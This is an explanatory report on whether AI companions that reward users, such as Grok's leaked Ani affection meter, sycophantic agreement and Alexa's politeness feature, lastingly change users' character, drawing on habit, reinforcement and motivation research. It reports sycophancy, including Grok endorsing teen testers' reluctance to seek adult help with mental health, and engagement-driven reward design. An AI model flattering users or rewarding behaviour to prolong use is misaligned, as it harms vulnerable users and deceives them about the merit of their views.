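# Whether AI companions that reward user behaviour lastingly change users' dispositions

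## How companions reward users, and what a lasting change would be

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker sold it for that purpose. Examples include Replika, the characters on Character.AI, and ChatGPT when someone confides in it every night. Millions of consumers use such systems as friends, mentors and romantic partners, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025), a bill analysis. The figure is imprecise, partly because people also use general assistants as companions. The committee quotes Robert Mahari and Pat Pataranutaporn, who analysed a million ChatGPT interaction logs and found that sexual role-play was the second most popular use.

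Many AI companions reward users for particular behaviour, some openly with scores and unlockable content, others less openly with warmth and agreement. People disagree about how this affects the way users treat other people. One view is that the rewarded behaviour becomes a habit. Another is that users keep how they behave with AI separate from how they behave with people. A third is that companions change what users expect of others and how they spend their time, but not their character.

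### Ani's affection score

Ani is an animated young woman in goth dress who talks with users of the Grok chatbot app and plays their girlfriend. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched the character in 2025 with a score for how each user treated it. The scoring rules are public because the settings file that contains them leaked, and the user cyoungberg posted it on the code-sharing site GitHub in *Grok Companion Extracted Params*.

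According to that file, the app sent the conversation to a language model with grading instructions, and the model determined how many points to add to or subtract from a "relationship meter". The app used three sets of instructions, for successive phases of the romance.

| What the user did | Early phase | Middle phase | Late phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary greeting | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kindness, creativity, real curiosity | +3 to +6 | +4 to +7 | +3 to +4 |
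| Interest in the character's life | +1 to +3 | +2 to +4 | +2 to +4 |
| Opening up about one's own life | +1 to +3 | +2 to +4 | +1 to +2 |
| Light romantic remark | +5 to +10 | +6 to +12 | +2 to +4 |
| Sexual compliment or topic | no bonus | no bonus | +5 to +10 |
| Rudeness | −3 to −8 | −4 to −10 | −5 to −10 |
| Advances too forward for the phase | −5 to −10 | −8 to −14 | no rule |

Friendliness and curiosity earned points, and rudeness lost them. But flirting earned more than curiosity in the first two phases, and sexual talk earned the most in the last. At the midpoint of each range, about fifteen kind and curious messages would take a user from the bottom of the meter to its top stage, as would about ten romantic remarks. If the meter worked as written, a user could get there in an evening's chat, which is little time to practise good manners.

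The meter ran from 0 to 100 over five stages, and the character's voice changed with each. The model was instructed to sound a little downhearted below 6 points, happy and curious from 6 to 35, and "sexy" and open to sexual topics above 75. Users also collected separate experience points ("exp"), and 200 of these unlocked a change of outfit at level 3. The Decoder's *Grok introduces interactive AI avatars for iOS app*, a news item from the launch, also mentions an NSFW mode (sexual content) among the features users could unlock by talking.

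The leak itself is well supported. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes how Grok's own website exposed the instructions behind Ani and other characters. A second copy of Ani's instructions, *xAI Ani System Prompt*, matches the character description in the GitHub file almost word for word. It also includes the line about answering in a happy, curious voice, which the GitHub file assigns to the 6-to-35 stage. This suggests that the stages affected the instructions the model received. The second copy has no scoring rules, however, so the point values rest on the GitHub upload alone.

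No reliable report settles whether the score still runs in late 2026. The last good check is Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). Testers at this American non-profit, which reviews media for families, used Grok between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that "streaks" of use unlocked clothing for the companions, and that spending time with a companion or doing things it "likes" raised the relationship level. In February the companions were drawing less engagement than xAI had expected, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. An anonymous review site, AI Companion Blog (2026), describes Ani's levels as working in April. It gives a range of −10 to +15 points per message, while the leaked rules run from −14 to +12, so either xAI had changed the numbers or the blogger got them wrong. The company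 has since changed its name, to judge by SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026).

### Points, warmth and agreement

A contingent reward is something the user wants that the system gives only after the user behaves in a particular way. Ani's points and outfits fit this definition. The company specifies which behaviour counts, software keeps score, and a researcher could in principle turn off the scoring without changing anything else.

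Warmth is harder to classify. Ani's instructions made its warmth depend on conduct too, since they tell the model to be "cold and distant" with anyone rude. But they also tell it to play a girlfriend who is "crazy in love" from the start, and in practice this second instruction seems to have had more effect. Tom's Guide's *I tried Grok's new companion feature* describes an "aggressive amount of love" whether the reviewer's replies were lively or listless. Affection that doesn't depend on what the user does cannot teach kindness or curiosity in particular, but it can still reward opening the app. When the reviewer came back after a break, Ani greeted them by saying that time moves slowly "when you're not here".

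Then there is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to affirm the user's views and actions whether or not they merit it. When Common Sense Media's testers, using teenage accounts, expressed reluctance to talk to adults about their mental health, Grok endorsed the reluctance. No score moved and no outfit appeared, but approval is something most people want, and here it followed a plan to avoid other people. (Experimenters can vary this kind of reward fairly easily, by instructing one model to agree and another to push back.)

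The three reward different behaviour. Ani's points rewarded conduct that xAI had chosen, including some good manners and a lot of flirting. Unconditional warmth rewards users for returning. Sycophancy rewards whatever attitude the user brings, whether considerate or resentful. Their effects on character, if any, should therefore differ too, so a finding about agreeable chatbots is little evidence about affection meters. The same app can also reward both good and bad behaviour, even on the same evening.

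### Reinforcement, schedules and extinction

Reinforcement occurs when a consequence makes the behaviour before it more frequent. If a user earns points for giving compliments but doesn't give them more often than before, the points have not reinforced the behaviour, even if the designers intended them to.

Psychologists call the rule that links behaviour to reward a schedule. On a fixed schedule, the reward comes after a set number of actions, such as a free coffee after every tenth purchase, or for the first action after a set time. On a variable schedule, the number or time changes unpredictably from one reward to the next, as with a slot machine. Laboratory work with animals and people has long shown that variable schedules based on the number of actions produce high, steady rates of response, without the pause that tends to follow a reward on a fixed schedule.

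Ani's meter mixed predictable and variable rewards. A kind question nearly always earned points, but the grading model set the number, from 3 to 6 in the early phase. The outfit unlocked at a fixed threshold. Other companies have relied more on unpredictable rewards. *A California bill that would regulate AI companion chatbots*, a news report, lists special messages, new storylines and rare responses among the "variable reward" tactics at Replika and Character.AI.

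California's SB 243, as it stood in April 2025, would have required operators to take reasonable steps against rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions", but the law that the governor approved that October, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), contains no such rule. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop companions giving minors "a system of rewards or affirmations" whose purpose is to reinforce behaviour or prolong use, whether or not the schedule is variable. "Affirmations" seems to cover praise as well as points. The Oregon law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West*.

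When a reward stops, the behaviour it encouraged usually fades, which psychologists call extinction. The behaviour may briefly become more frequent first, as when someone repeatedly presses a lift button that isn't working. It fades more slowly after unpredictable rewards than after regular ones, and one reason is that the learner takes longer to notice the change. If a companion has always given a special message after every fifth compliment, the user can tell that something has changed the first time a fifth compliment brings nothing. If each compliment instead has a one-in-five chance of earning the message, ten failures in a row will happen by luck about 11% of the time (0.8^10), and it takes fourteen failures in a row for the probability to fall below one in twenty.

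Extinction doesn't erase the learning, either. A behaviour that has faded can return after a break, or when the person goes back to the place where it was rewarded. Both facts complicate any claim about lasting change. If a user keeps complimenting Ani for weeks after the meter disappears, the habit may only be fading slowly, and the user may be treating colleagues exactly as before.

### What counts as a disposition

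A disposition is a tendency to act, feel or judge in a certain way across many situations. A patient person, for example, lets a colleague finish, waits while a child ties a shoelace and stays civil with the call centre more often than most people do, though not every time. Because the tendency lies in an average over many occasions, a single patient act or outburst is poor evidence of whether someone has it.

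A change in mood, belief or skill can look like a change in disposition. After a pleasant hour with Ani, a user may be in a good mood and be nice to a flatmate, but only until the mood passes, probably the same day. A user may come to believe that people like questions about themselves, and still never ask any. Someone can also learn to frame a good follow-up question but use it only in job interviews. That person has gained a skill, but a changed disposition would affect what they tend to do when nobody is assessing them.

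A disposition is most easily confused with a habit that belongs to one setting. A user might type a warm greeting whenever the app opens, because the opening screen has become the cue, but be curt with family at breakfast. Even if the greeting became automatic and lasted for years, it would not be evidence of how that person treats people.

Mood, belief and skill still matter, since any of them might help a disposition develop. But they are much easier to measure than a disposition, and a questionnaire at the end of a chat session will mostly pick up mood and belief.

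### Four links

Suppose a companion awards affection points for patient questions, meaning ones that follow up on what the character has just said instead of changing the subject. Ani's rules came close to this, since they rewarded interest in the character's life. Suppose also that the user starts out as someone who interrupts. Four things have to happen for the reward to lastingly change this user's disposition.

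The reward has to change how the user behaves in the app, so that they ask patient questions more often than they would if the same companion gave no points. This could fail because the user ignores the meter. The count of patient questions could also rise without the user becoming more patient, for example if they find three stock questions that always score and paste them in until the outfit unlocks.

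Then the conduct has to carry over to dealings with people, which researchers call spillover. For example, the user's sister rings about trouble at work, and the user asks what happened next instead of cutting in with advice as they once would have. Her call is quite different from a chat with the character, which was always available and had an instruction to be charming. The sister awards no points, may be tired, cross or long-winded, and may not thank the user for listening.

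A change in disposition has to show up across many situations. A late-night phone call with a sister is much like a late-night chat with Ani, but a budget meeting, a queue at the pharmacy or an argument about politics is not. If a user's new patience appears only on calls with the sister, she benefits, but the change is in one relationship rather than in the user's disposition.

The change also has to persist after the reward ends. For example, the user's patience should still be measurable six months after the company removes the meter or the user deletes the app. Six months is arbitrary, but a weekend would clearly be too short, because some behaviour fades slowly once the rewards stop. Other people may also begin to reward the behaviour. If the sister starts to ring more often because the calls go better, the extra contact with her now rewards the patience that the points began. That should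 still count as a lasting change, since the app started it and no longer sustains it.

A person can accept some of these links and reject others, and much of the disagreement about companions comes from people arguing about different links. The doubts also compound. Someone who gives each link a 70% chance of holding, if the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain only about 24%. The same four links apply when a companion rewards worse conduct. If a sycophantic companion replaces the meter and praises the user's contempt for an ex-partner, all four must hold before anyone can say the user has become a more contemptuous person.

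Companions might also change people in ways that don't depend on rewards. A user who spends every evening with Ani sees less of their sister, whether or not Ani awards points. That would be an effect of companions, but it would not show that rewarding behaviour changes dispositions. A study has to be able to separate the effects of rewards from these other effects.

### How researchers would measure the change

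Researchers usually test this with a randomised trial. They assign people to groups by chance, so the groups differ only by luck at the start, and any later difference too large to be luck must come from what the researchers did. Here the control group, which goes without the thing being tested, should get the same companion with the same warmth, but no points for patient questions. If the control group had no companion, researchers would be testing a broader question, because a difference could come from the points, the company or the hours on the phone.

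Preregistration is a public record of a study's hypotheses and planned analysis, made before anyone sees the data. It guards against researchers choosing which result to report after seeing them all. Patience can easily be measured in twenty ways, including interruptions, follow-up questions, waiting times and a sister's ratings. If the points have no effect, and each measure independently has the customary 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive among the twenty is about 64%. A team that reports only that result can mislead readers even if it is sincere.

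Researchers often express the size of a difference as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals typically vary. Suppose that in a ten-minute talk with a friend, people in the points group ask 6 patient questions on average, the control group asks 5, and the standard deviation is 4. Then d is 1/4, or 0.25. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If both groups follow the usual bell curve, a d of 0.25 means that a random member of the points group would ask more patient questions than a random member of the control group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. Nobody would notice that difference in a single friend. It might matter across millions of users, but d alone is not enough to determine whether it does.

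Many studies have no groups to compare. Researchers instead ask people how much they use companions and how patient they are, and report a correlation r, a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely the two move together. Zero means no straight-line relation, and at 1 or −1 each measure predicts the other perfectly. With groups of equal size, a d of 0.25 corresponds to an r of about 0.12. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other, in this case about 1.5%. A correlation from a survey also can't establish what caused the relation. If heavy users of companions are less patient with people, the companions may have made them so, or impatient people may prefer companions because they reply without delay.

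## The view that rewarded conduct becomes habit

People who think companions shape character usually start with how much practice users get. Someone who chats with Ani for an hour every evening may send the character more messages in a week than they send any friend, and every message gets a response. On this view, users' manners with Ani carry over to other people, just as bad piano technique practised for an hour a night carries over to a concert. This happens even if users know that Ani is software and don't want to change.

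The argument runs as follows:

1. Acts that people repeat, and that bring a reward, become automatic.
2. Talk with an AI shares cues with talk between people, so people can set off the same automatic acts.
3. People infer what they are like partly from what they do, so a user who is kind or contemptuous every night comes to see themselves that way.
4. The habit therefore generalises from the app to family, colleagues and strangers.

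The General Aggression Model, which psychologists have used to predict harm from violent video games, has much the same shape.

### How long a habit takes

Psychologists generally think of a habit as a learned link between a cue and an act, so that the cue prompts the act without a fresh decision. In the best-known study of how such links form, Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2010), in *How are habits formed*, asked 96 volunteers to choose something healthy, such as eating fruit with lunch, and to do it after the same daily cue for 84 days. The volunteers regularly rated how automatic the act felt, on a scale from 0 to 42. The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's scores:

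y = a − b·e^(−cx)

Here y is the automaticity score on day x, a is the plateau, b is the distance from the starting score to the plateau, and c sets how fast the score rises. With the median value of each (a = 35, b = 30, c = 0.042), a person starts at 5, reaches about 15 after ten days and 26 after thirty, and then slowly approaches 35. The median time to reach 95% of the plateau was 66 days, and missing a single day had little effect.

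This supports the first premise fairly well. Ordinary acts did become more automatic outside the laboratory, and most of the gain came early, so a month of evenings with a companion could be enough to matter. But the 66-day figure comes from only 39 of the 82 people who supplied enough data. Their scores fitted the curve, and they had typically kept to their routine on 88% of the days they reported. Their times ranged from 18 to 254 days, and the longest are extrapolations, since the study ended after 84. Lally answers "No" to the title question of the University of Surrey's *Does it really take 66 days to form a habit* (2026). In *The Shape of Habits*, De Wit, Bieleke and colleagues planned a repeat with 800 people because the original sample was so small.

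Eating fruit is much simpler than listening to someone who is upset. Exercise took about one and a half times as long to become automatic as eating or drinking did, although the groups were too small for that difference to be reliable. In *What is habit and how can it be used* (2024), Gardner, Rebar and colleagues argue that habit can still play a part in complex behaviour, because a cue can start an act that the person then carries out thoughtfully. For example, a habit might prompt a user to ask their sister a question, but the user would still have to think of a good one.

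The evidence on rewards is thinner. Lally's volunteers got no reward for performing the act, but they had chosen something they wanted to do, and for many of them repetition was enough to form a habit. Judah's 2015 doctoral thesis, which covered flossing, found that repetition built automaticity more effectively when people experienced the act as rewarding. But the review *Creatures of habit* warns that external rewards can reduce people's own motivation to continue, and so hinder habit formation. Ani's points might help or hinder a habit, depending on whether the user enjoys the conversation or is working towards the outfit.

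Timing is also a problem. A user could have filled Ani's meter in an evening, while the fastest of Lally's 39 people needed 18 days to form a habit. Users can send dozens of messages a day, but Lally's volunteers performed their act once a day, so the study doesn't show whether more frequent repetition forms habits faster.

This view is weakest in explaining what happens when the reward stops mattering. The standard laboratory test of a habit is whether someone continues to perform an act after its reward has lost its value. Animals often do after long training, but people mostly don't, or at least researchers have struggled to make them. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to induce habits experimentally, and *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2024) calls habits "extremely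 hard to elicit in the lab". The preprint *Experimental habit formation using smartphone applications* reports no robust sign of habits after prolonged training on a phone, though it also questions whether the standard test can detect them in humans.

Gardner and colleagues add that people who want to stop a habitual act and have enough self-control will usually succeed over time. They conclude that a habit may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a lasting change in behaviour. So a user who became curt through habit, noticed it and disliked it could probably stop. The argument is stronger for users who don't notice, or who see nothing wrong with it.

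### Shared cues

Cues trigger habits, so a habit that someone learned with Ani will carry over to conversations with their sister only if those conversations supply the same cue. *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to think they do. Like people, chatbots take turns, respond to what the user has just said and stay on the subject, and habits spread more readily between settings that seem alike. Researchers have also known for decades that people apply social rules such as politeness to computers. In their Atlantic essay *Don't Talk to People Like They're Chatbots*, Cahn and Schneier (2024) describe noticing themselves typing "please" to ChatGPT. Gu and colleagues suggest that if people can bring manners from human conversation to machines, they can also bring manners learned with machines to human conversation.

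However, habits depend on stable settings. Bürgler, Milyavskaya and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Habit*, followed 254 people for six months and found that some habits strengthened while others decayed, and that habits were stronger where people performed the act in a stable context. The cue for being charming to Ani might be the turn-taking, which is also present in a conversation with the sister. It might equally be the phone, the late hour, the goth dress or the meter, which are absent from that conversation. Nobody has established which features of a chat prompt the behaviour. They probably differ between typing to an animated girlfriend and speaking aloud to a voice assistant in the kitchen, where the setting is much closer to that of a conversation with a person. Gu and colleagues accept that the remaining differences between AI and human company may weaken the carry-over.

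### Self-perception

Self-perception could lead users to repeat a behaviour in settings that share almost no cues with the app. The psychologist Daryl Bem proposed self-perception theory in 1965. According to EBSCO's *Self-perception theory (SPT)*, people learn about their own attitudes and feelings partly by observing their behaviour and its circumstances, much as an onlooker would. They rely on this more when their inner signals are weak or ambiguous. A user who has asked Ani patient questions all month might decide that they are a patient person, and then try to be patient in a budget meeting.

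That condition about weak inner signals limits where the theory applies. Greenwald (1975), comparing the theory with a rival, points out that it predicts less change when people have their original attitude clearly in mind. Most adults have decades of evidence about how they treat others. A fourteen-year-old has less, which is one reason to expect larger effects in the young, if there are any.

Circumstances also affect what people infer from behaviour. When a man compliments his manager the day before a pay review, onlookers don't conclude that he is generous, and by Bem's reasoning he shouldn't either. Similarly, a user who can see that compliments earn points can explain them by the points. This creates a tension in the habit argument, because the more obvious a reward is, the less users should learn about themselves from earning it. Points may get people to give compliments without convincing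 them that they are kind. Warmth and agreement seem more likely to change how users see themselves, because users may not recognise them as rewards.

Even a behaviour that fits someone's self-image may not encourage similar behaviour elsewhere. Gu and colleagues cite research in which people who recycle at work are more likely to recycle at home, but also a review of moral self-licensing, the tendency of people who have just done something good to feel freer to do something bad. After an evening of being kind to Ani, a user might ask their flatmate about her day, or might feel they have already been kind enough and not ask.

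### Norm leakage

Cahn and Schneier worried that people who command chatbots all day would learn to speak to each other with "the cold precision of a programmer talking to a computer". Gu and colleagues turned this worry into the hypothesis that communication habits people acquire with AI carry over into how they talk to and judge other people. They call this norm leakage.

A user types a terse command such as "shorter, less formal" because it works as well as a courteous request and takes less effort. The model complies at once, often with some flattery, because developers train models partly on human ratings and raters tend to favour agreeable answers. The user learns that bluntness has no bad consequences, since nobody takes offence or asks for a reason. On this view, bluntness becomes a habit after many such exchanges, and the user brings it to conversations with people. Users' approval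 of compliant answers also helps train models to be more compliant, which reinforces the pattern.

Gu and colleagues think sycophancy multiplies the effect. Someone who spends hours with an articulate, capable AI partner that rarely objects may come to expect people, too, to be highly competent and have very little will of their own. When a colleague asks why the report should be shorter, this user sees obstruction in a question they would once have found reasonable.

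It is doubtful that the model's compliance rewards bluntness in particular. Gu and colleagues describe systems that oblige users whether or not they are polite. If so, compliance rewards using the model, and the only reward for being curt is saving a few keystrokes. That reward is small, though someone might get it a hundred times a day. The account fits Ani poorly, because its meter penalised rudeness, the style that Gu and colleagues fear. It is a much better fit for a general assistant that someone commands at work and confides in at night.

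Gu and colleagues cite several short experiments, including one in which people who had interacted with an AI judged a stranger's work more harshly, but they write that "the durability and real-world magnitude of these effects remain unclear". They also note that messaging apps were already making people brief, and that some users may practise patience or empathy with AI. Cahn and Schneier are just as unsure of the scale, and say the harm might affect one user in a billion or a large share of users. Norm leakage is at present a plausible mechanism, proposed as a hypothesis to test.

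### Philosophical versions

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle held that people become just by doing just acts and brave by doing brave ones, as builders learn by building. He added that practice can also instil bad habits, as playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones. These are empirical claims, and a study could show that they are false of AI companions. But no study could refute his standard for virtue, which is that the virtuous person knows what they are doing, chooses it for its own sake and acts from a settled character. A user who is kind to Ani to get the outfit does not meet this standard. An Aristotelian could fairly reply that children also behave well for praise at first and come to care about the behaviour later. But children have parents who explain how their behaviour affects others, whereas Ani's meter only added points.

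Immanuel Kant's argument about animals looks closer to the case of AI, because it doesn't depend on what the victim is owed. Kant thought that people have no direct duties to animals but should still not be cruel to them, because cruelty dulls people's sympathy and makes them harder in their dealings with one another. In his lectures, Kant supported this with a story, widely circulated at the time, that England kept butchers off juries because they were used to death. The argument depends entirely on the empirical prediction that cruelty hardens people, so if someone could torment animals every day and remain just as gentle with people, Kant would need another reason to object.

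Kate Darling, who studies how people relate to robots, extended this reasoning to machines in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*. She observes that when a toddler kicks a robotic pet, parents step in partly to protect an expensive toy and partly to keep the child from learning to kick living things. She argues that if people respond to lifelike robots much as they do to animals, there is a case for laws against abusing them. The strength of that case depends on how good the evidence is that people do respond this way and that cruelty to robots leads to cruelty to living things.

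The philosopher Robert Sparrow's argument depends less on empirical evidence. He argues that cruelty to a robot can show a vicious character even if the person never mistreats a human being, so an experiment that found no carry-over would not refute him. He doesn't think kindness to a robot shows virtue in the same way, because virtue requires people to respond well to how things really are, and a robot has no feelings to be considerate of. If this is right, a companion could make its users worse more easily than it could make them better. But Sparrow's view is about how to judge conduct, and it gives no reason to expect users to treat other people differently.

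Shannon Vallor, another philosopher of technology, argues that moral skills such as caring for others need practice, and that people can lose them when machines take over the tasks that provide it. A companion that is never ill or tired and never needs a favour gives its user little practice in caring for anyone. The argument combines an empirical claim, that people lose such skills through disuse, with a moral claim, that a life without them would be worse even if everybody got the care they needed.

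### Rewarding patience and politeness

If rewarded conduct becomes character, a well-designed system should be able to improve its users. Gu and colleagues suggest that such a system could answer blunt commands without grovelling, respond to demeaning requests calmly but firmly, and tell users when they have crossed a line.

In 2018, Amazon introduced a simpler reward for children called Magic Word, a feature in which its voice assistant Alexa thanked them for asking nicely when they said "please". This is a very pure contingent reward, and it suits the habit argument better than Ani's meter does. The child says the word aloud, in the same home and often in the same kind of request they would make to a parent, so many of the cues are shared. The child's view of themselves is still forming, and parents can go on rewarding the word after Alexa stops. But a child can learn "please" merely as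 a word that gets them what they want. Saying it more often at dinner would be a real change in conduct, but a much smaller one than becoming more considerate.

Adults have tried more ambitious versions, such as apps that coach people towards personality traits they want. Users of these apps choose what to change, whereas xAI chose the behaviour that Ani rewards. This difference may matter because, according to the review *Time to Form a Habit*, people form stronger habits when they pick the behaviour themselves.

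Some users say AI companions have improved them. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, interviewed 16 people who had had a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. One woman called hers "a trial run" and said its pep talks had given her the confidence to make friends when she started college. Another said she had learned to tell a boyfriend when she was upset instead of keeping it in until she exploded. A third, who grew up in a family quick to anger, said her companion had taught her to pause and name what she felt. She said she was now more patient with other people and calmer when they lashed out at her.

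These accounts can't establish a change in disposition, though they sound very like one. Chen and Hiniker caution that they recorded perceived effects, not causal ones. Nobody measured the women's patience or confidence before they met their companions, and there was no comparison group of similar people without companions. Starting college changes people's social lives anyway. The participants were also willing to discuss an AI romance with researchers, and they were describing themselves from memory. Someone whose companion keeps telling her that she is funny and clever may well rate her social skills more highly even if they haven't improved.

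De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, cites a survey in which 18% of American teenagers said they used companions to practise social interaction. That figure doesn't show whether the practice improved their social skills, and De Freitas considers the evidence that companions help people in the rest of their lives tentative.

The interviews also provide little evidence about rewards. The women mostly credited advice, encouragement and a good example, which a friend or a book might also have given them. They did not say that their companions had rewarded them for being patient. The woman from the angry family also said that after so much validation from her companion, she found it harder to comfort other people. Her friends and relatives could better judge both this difficulty and the improvement she reported, but Chen and Hiniker interviewed only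 the users.

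## The view that people keep AI and human company apart

Those who doubt that companions shape character think users can behave one way with an AI companion such as Ani and another way with people, just as someone can shout at a football match and speak quietly in a hospital on the same evening. A user may flirt with Ani and pay compliments all night because the meter rewards it, and still talk to their sister exactly as before. The case for this view draws mostly on psychology older than chatbots, and partly on the history of earlier scares about new media.

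### Learning where a reward applies

In discrimination learning, a person or animal learns to act in a certain way only where doing so brings a reward. A pigeon that gets grain for pecking under a green light, but not under a red one, soon pecks almost only under the green. The contrast between rewarded and unrewarded conditions strongly affects how far the behaviour carries over to new signals. In 1960, Jenkins and Harrison trained pigeons to peck for food while a tone played. Birds that heard the tone throughout training later pecked about as often at other pitches. Birds that also had silent periods, when pecking brought no food, pecked much less as the pitch moved away from the training tone.

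Ani's users get a similar contrast every day, because the meter and the outfits exist only in the app. Adults hardly need trial and error to learn this, since they already know that a flatmate doesn't award points. This weakens the argument from shared cues. Turn-taking occurs in both chats with Ani and calls with the sister, so it doesn't indicate when a reward is available. Animals tend to ignore such cues in favour of ones that predict the reward better, and in Ani's case the better cue is the meter.

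Once xAI removes the meter, compliments to Ani earn nothing and should become rarer, a process called extinction. Compliments to the sister never earned points, so if the habit had spread to her, it should start to fade even sooner. Psychiatric hospitals used a similar reward system from the 1960s, giving patients tokens for conduct such as dressing themselves, which they could exchange for privileges. Kazdin and Bootzin reviewed these "token economies" in 1972 and found that the conduct usually declined once the tokens stopped. Therapists who wanted it to last had to plan for that, for example by choosing behaviour that other people would go on rewarding.

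But people outside the app also reward some of what Ani rewarded. Relatives warm to someone who asks about their day, so a user has no reason to learn that only Ani rewards curiosity. Colleagues, however, would object to heavy flirting, and friends soon tire of contempt for an ex-partner, which a sycophantic companion praises. Discrimination learning therefore predicts that conduct only the app rewards, including much of what critics fear, will stay mostly within the app, while ordinary good manners will be much more likely to carry over to people. Children may also separate AI from human company less neatly than adults do, since Hiniker and colleagues found that children tried out a nonsense word, "bungo", on their parents after a talking agent had taught it to them.

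### Overjustification

Affection points might even leave users less kind than before. When people expect a reward for something they already enjoy, they may become less interested in doing it for its own sake, an effect psychologists call overjustification. In one explanation, based on self-perception theory, a user who has always been curious about others starts earning points for curious questions, concludes that the points are why they ask, and loses interest when the points stop.

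Lepper, Greene and Nisbett demonstrated the effect in 1973 with nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some children a certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise, and gave the rest nothing. One to two weeks later, with no certificates on offer, the children who had been promised one spent about 9% of their free play drawing, compared with 17% for those who had received nothing and 18% for those who had received a surprise certificate.

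*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) pooled 128 studies of this kind. Its main measure was free choice, meaning how much people kept doing the task once the reward had ended and they could do as they liked. It also covered how interesting people said the task was.

| What the reward was for | Nearest equivalent with Ani | Free choice (d) | Stated interest (d) |
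|---|---|---|---|
| Doing the task at all | Clothing for a streak of use | −0.40 | −0.15 |
| Finishing the task | An outfit at 200 experience points | −0.36 | −0.17 |
| Doing the task well | More points for a more creative message | −0.28 | no reliable effect |
| Praise alone | Warmth and agreement | +0.33 | +0.31 |

A d of −0.40 means a randomly chosen member of the rewarded group would show less interest than a randomly chosen member of the unrewarded group about 61% of the time. The effect is modest but larger than many in this field. Praise had the opposite effect, so these results give no reason to think that a companion's warmth or agreement makes anyone less kind.

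Researchers disputed these findings for years. In 1994 Cameron and Pierce had pooled much of the same literature and concluded that the harm from rewards was limited and easy to prevent. When they and Eisenberger criticised the 1999 analysis, Deci, Ryan and Koestner (1999) replied in *The undermining effect is a reality after all* that the critics had abandoned or failed to defend many of their earlier claims. They also called one of the critics' new analyses invalid because it confused locus of control with locus of causality. Locus of control concerns whether people think their own actions determine what they get, while locus of causality concerns whether they feel that an action comes from themselves or from outside pressure. A user who knows exactly which remarks earn points has full control of Ani's meter, but may still feel pressured by it to say certain things.

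The two camps disagree less about the results than they seem to. Both find that praise increases interest. The critics accept that rewards do harm when people already like the task and the reward is tangible, promised in advance and only loosely tied to how well they do. But they also find that rewards increase motivation for dull tasks, and that rewards closely tied to performance do no harm. On either account, the points could reduce the motivation of a user who already enjoys asking the character questions, but may increase it in one who finds small talk tedious. A meter that awards points for nearly every kind remark is close to the arrangement that both camps think harmful, if an animated outfit counts as a tangible reward.

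### Paying for kindness

Most of this research used tasks such as puzzles and drawing, which are very different from acts of kindness. The evidence on rewarded kindness is more mixed. The review *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* describes an experiment by Warneken and Tomasello in which 20-month-olds helped less after being rewarded for helping, and one by Ulber and colleagues in which 3-year-olds likewise shared less. Yet Guttmann and colleagues found that more 4- and 5-year-olds helped when they knew they would be rewarded for it. These results are compatible, because the children in Guttmann's study still had a reward to gain, while the others had already received theirs. According to a second review, *Why help others?*, material rewards reduced the toddlers' helping but praise did not.

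Adults show a similar split. In *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives on prosocial behavior* (2024), students who received small payments for collecting charitable donations brought in less than students who received no incentive. Students who received a non-monetary incentive brought in more than either group. Affection points aren't money, so they may work like the non-monetary incentive. But the study's result is about what people do while the incentive is on offer, and this report is about what they do afterwards.

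Studies conflict on that question. *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (2024) reports eight laboratory experiments on gift exchange, in which people can repay generous treatment with extra effort. Incentive contracts could reduce this voluntary cooperation even after they ended. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, a meta-analysis covering 2,894 people who live off natural resources and 44,540 of their decisions, found that, on average, payments increased conservation while they lasted and did not harm it after they ended. Lancker et al. (2025) found that private incentives reduced charitable giving even beyond the range that the incentives covered, most of all among generous donors. If affection points work in the same way, they would reduce kindness most among the kindest users.

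The overjustification argument is hard to reconcile with the rest of the view. If users keep Ani and their sister apart, any loss of motive should also stay in the app, and they should only grow bored of being nice to Ani. The points could make them less kind to their sister only if the effect spilled over, which the argument from discrimination learning denies. A sceptic can argue from overjustification that rewards might backfire, or from discrimination learning that they don't matter outside the app, but would need to explain why both apply to the same user.

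### Two opposite doubts about character

Situationism is the view that behaviour depends much more on circumstances than on broad traits such as honesty or kindness. The psychologist Walter Mischel made the best-known case for it in 1968, arguing that measures of a trait rarely correlate above about 0.30 with what people do in a particular situation. Some of his evidence came from the 1920s, when Hartshorne and May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. Children who cheated in one test were often honest in another, and the average correlation between different tests was only about 0.23.

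In *Lack of Character* (2002), the philosopher John Doris used these findings to argue against Aristotle's account of virtue. Doris relied on experiments such as Darley and Batson's, in which trainee priests and ministers passed a man slumped in a doorway on their way to give a talk. Of those with time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those in a great hurry. Doris concluded that people mostly have local traits, tied to narrow kinds of situation. By this reasoning, Ani could at most make users patient in a similarly narrow situation, such as talking to Ani late in the evening while the meter is running.

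Trait psychologists reply that a single act is a poor measure of anything. If behaviour on any two occasions correlates at r, then an average over k occasions correlates with an average over another k at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With Hartshorne and May's correlation of 0.23 and twenty occasions on each side, this comes to about 0.86. So the children's results are compatible with a strong general tendency to be honest that shows only over many occasions.

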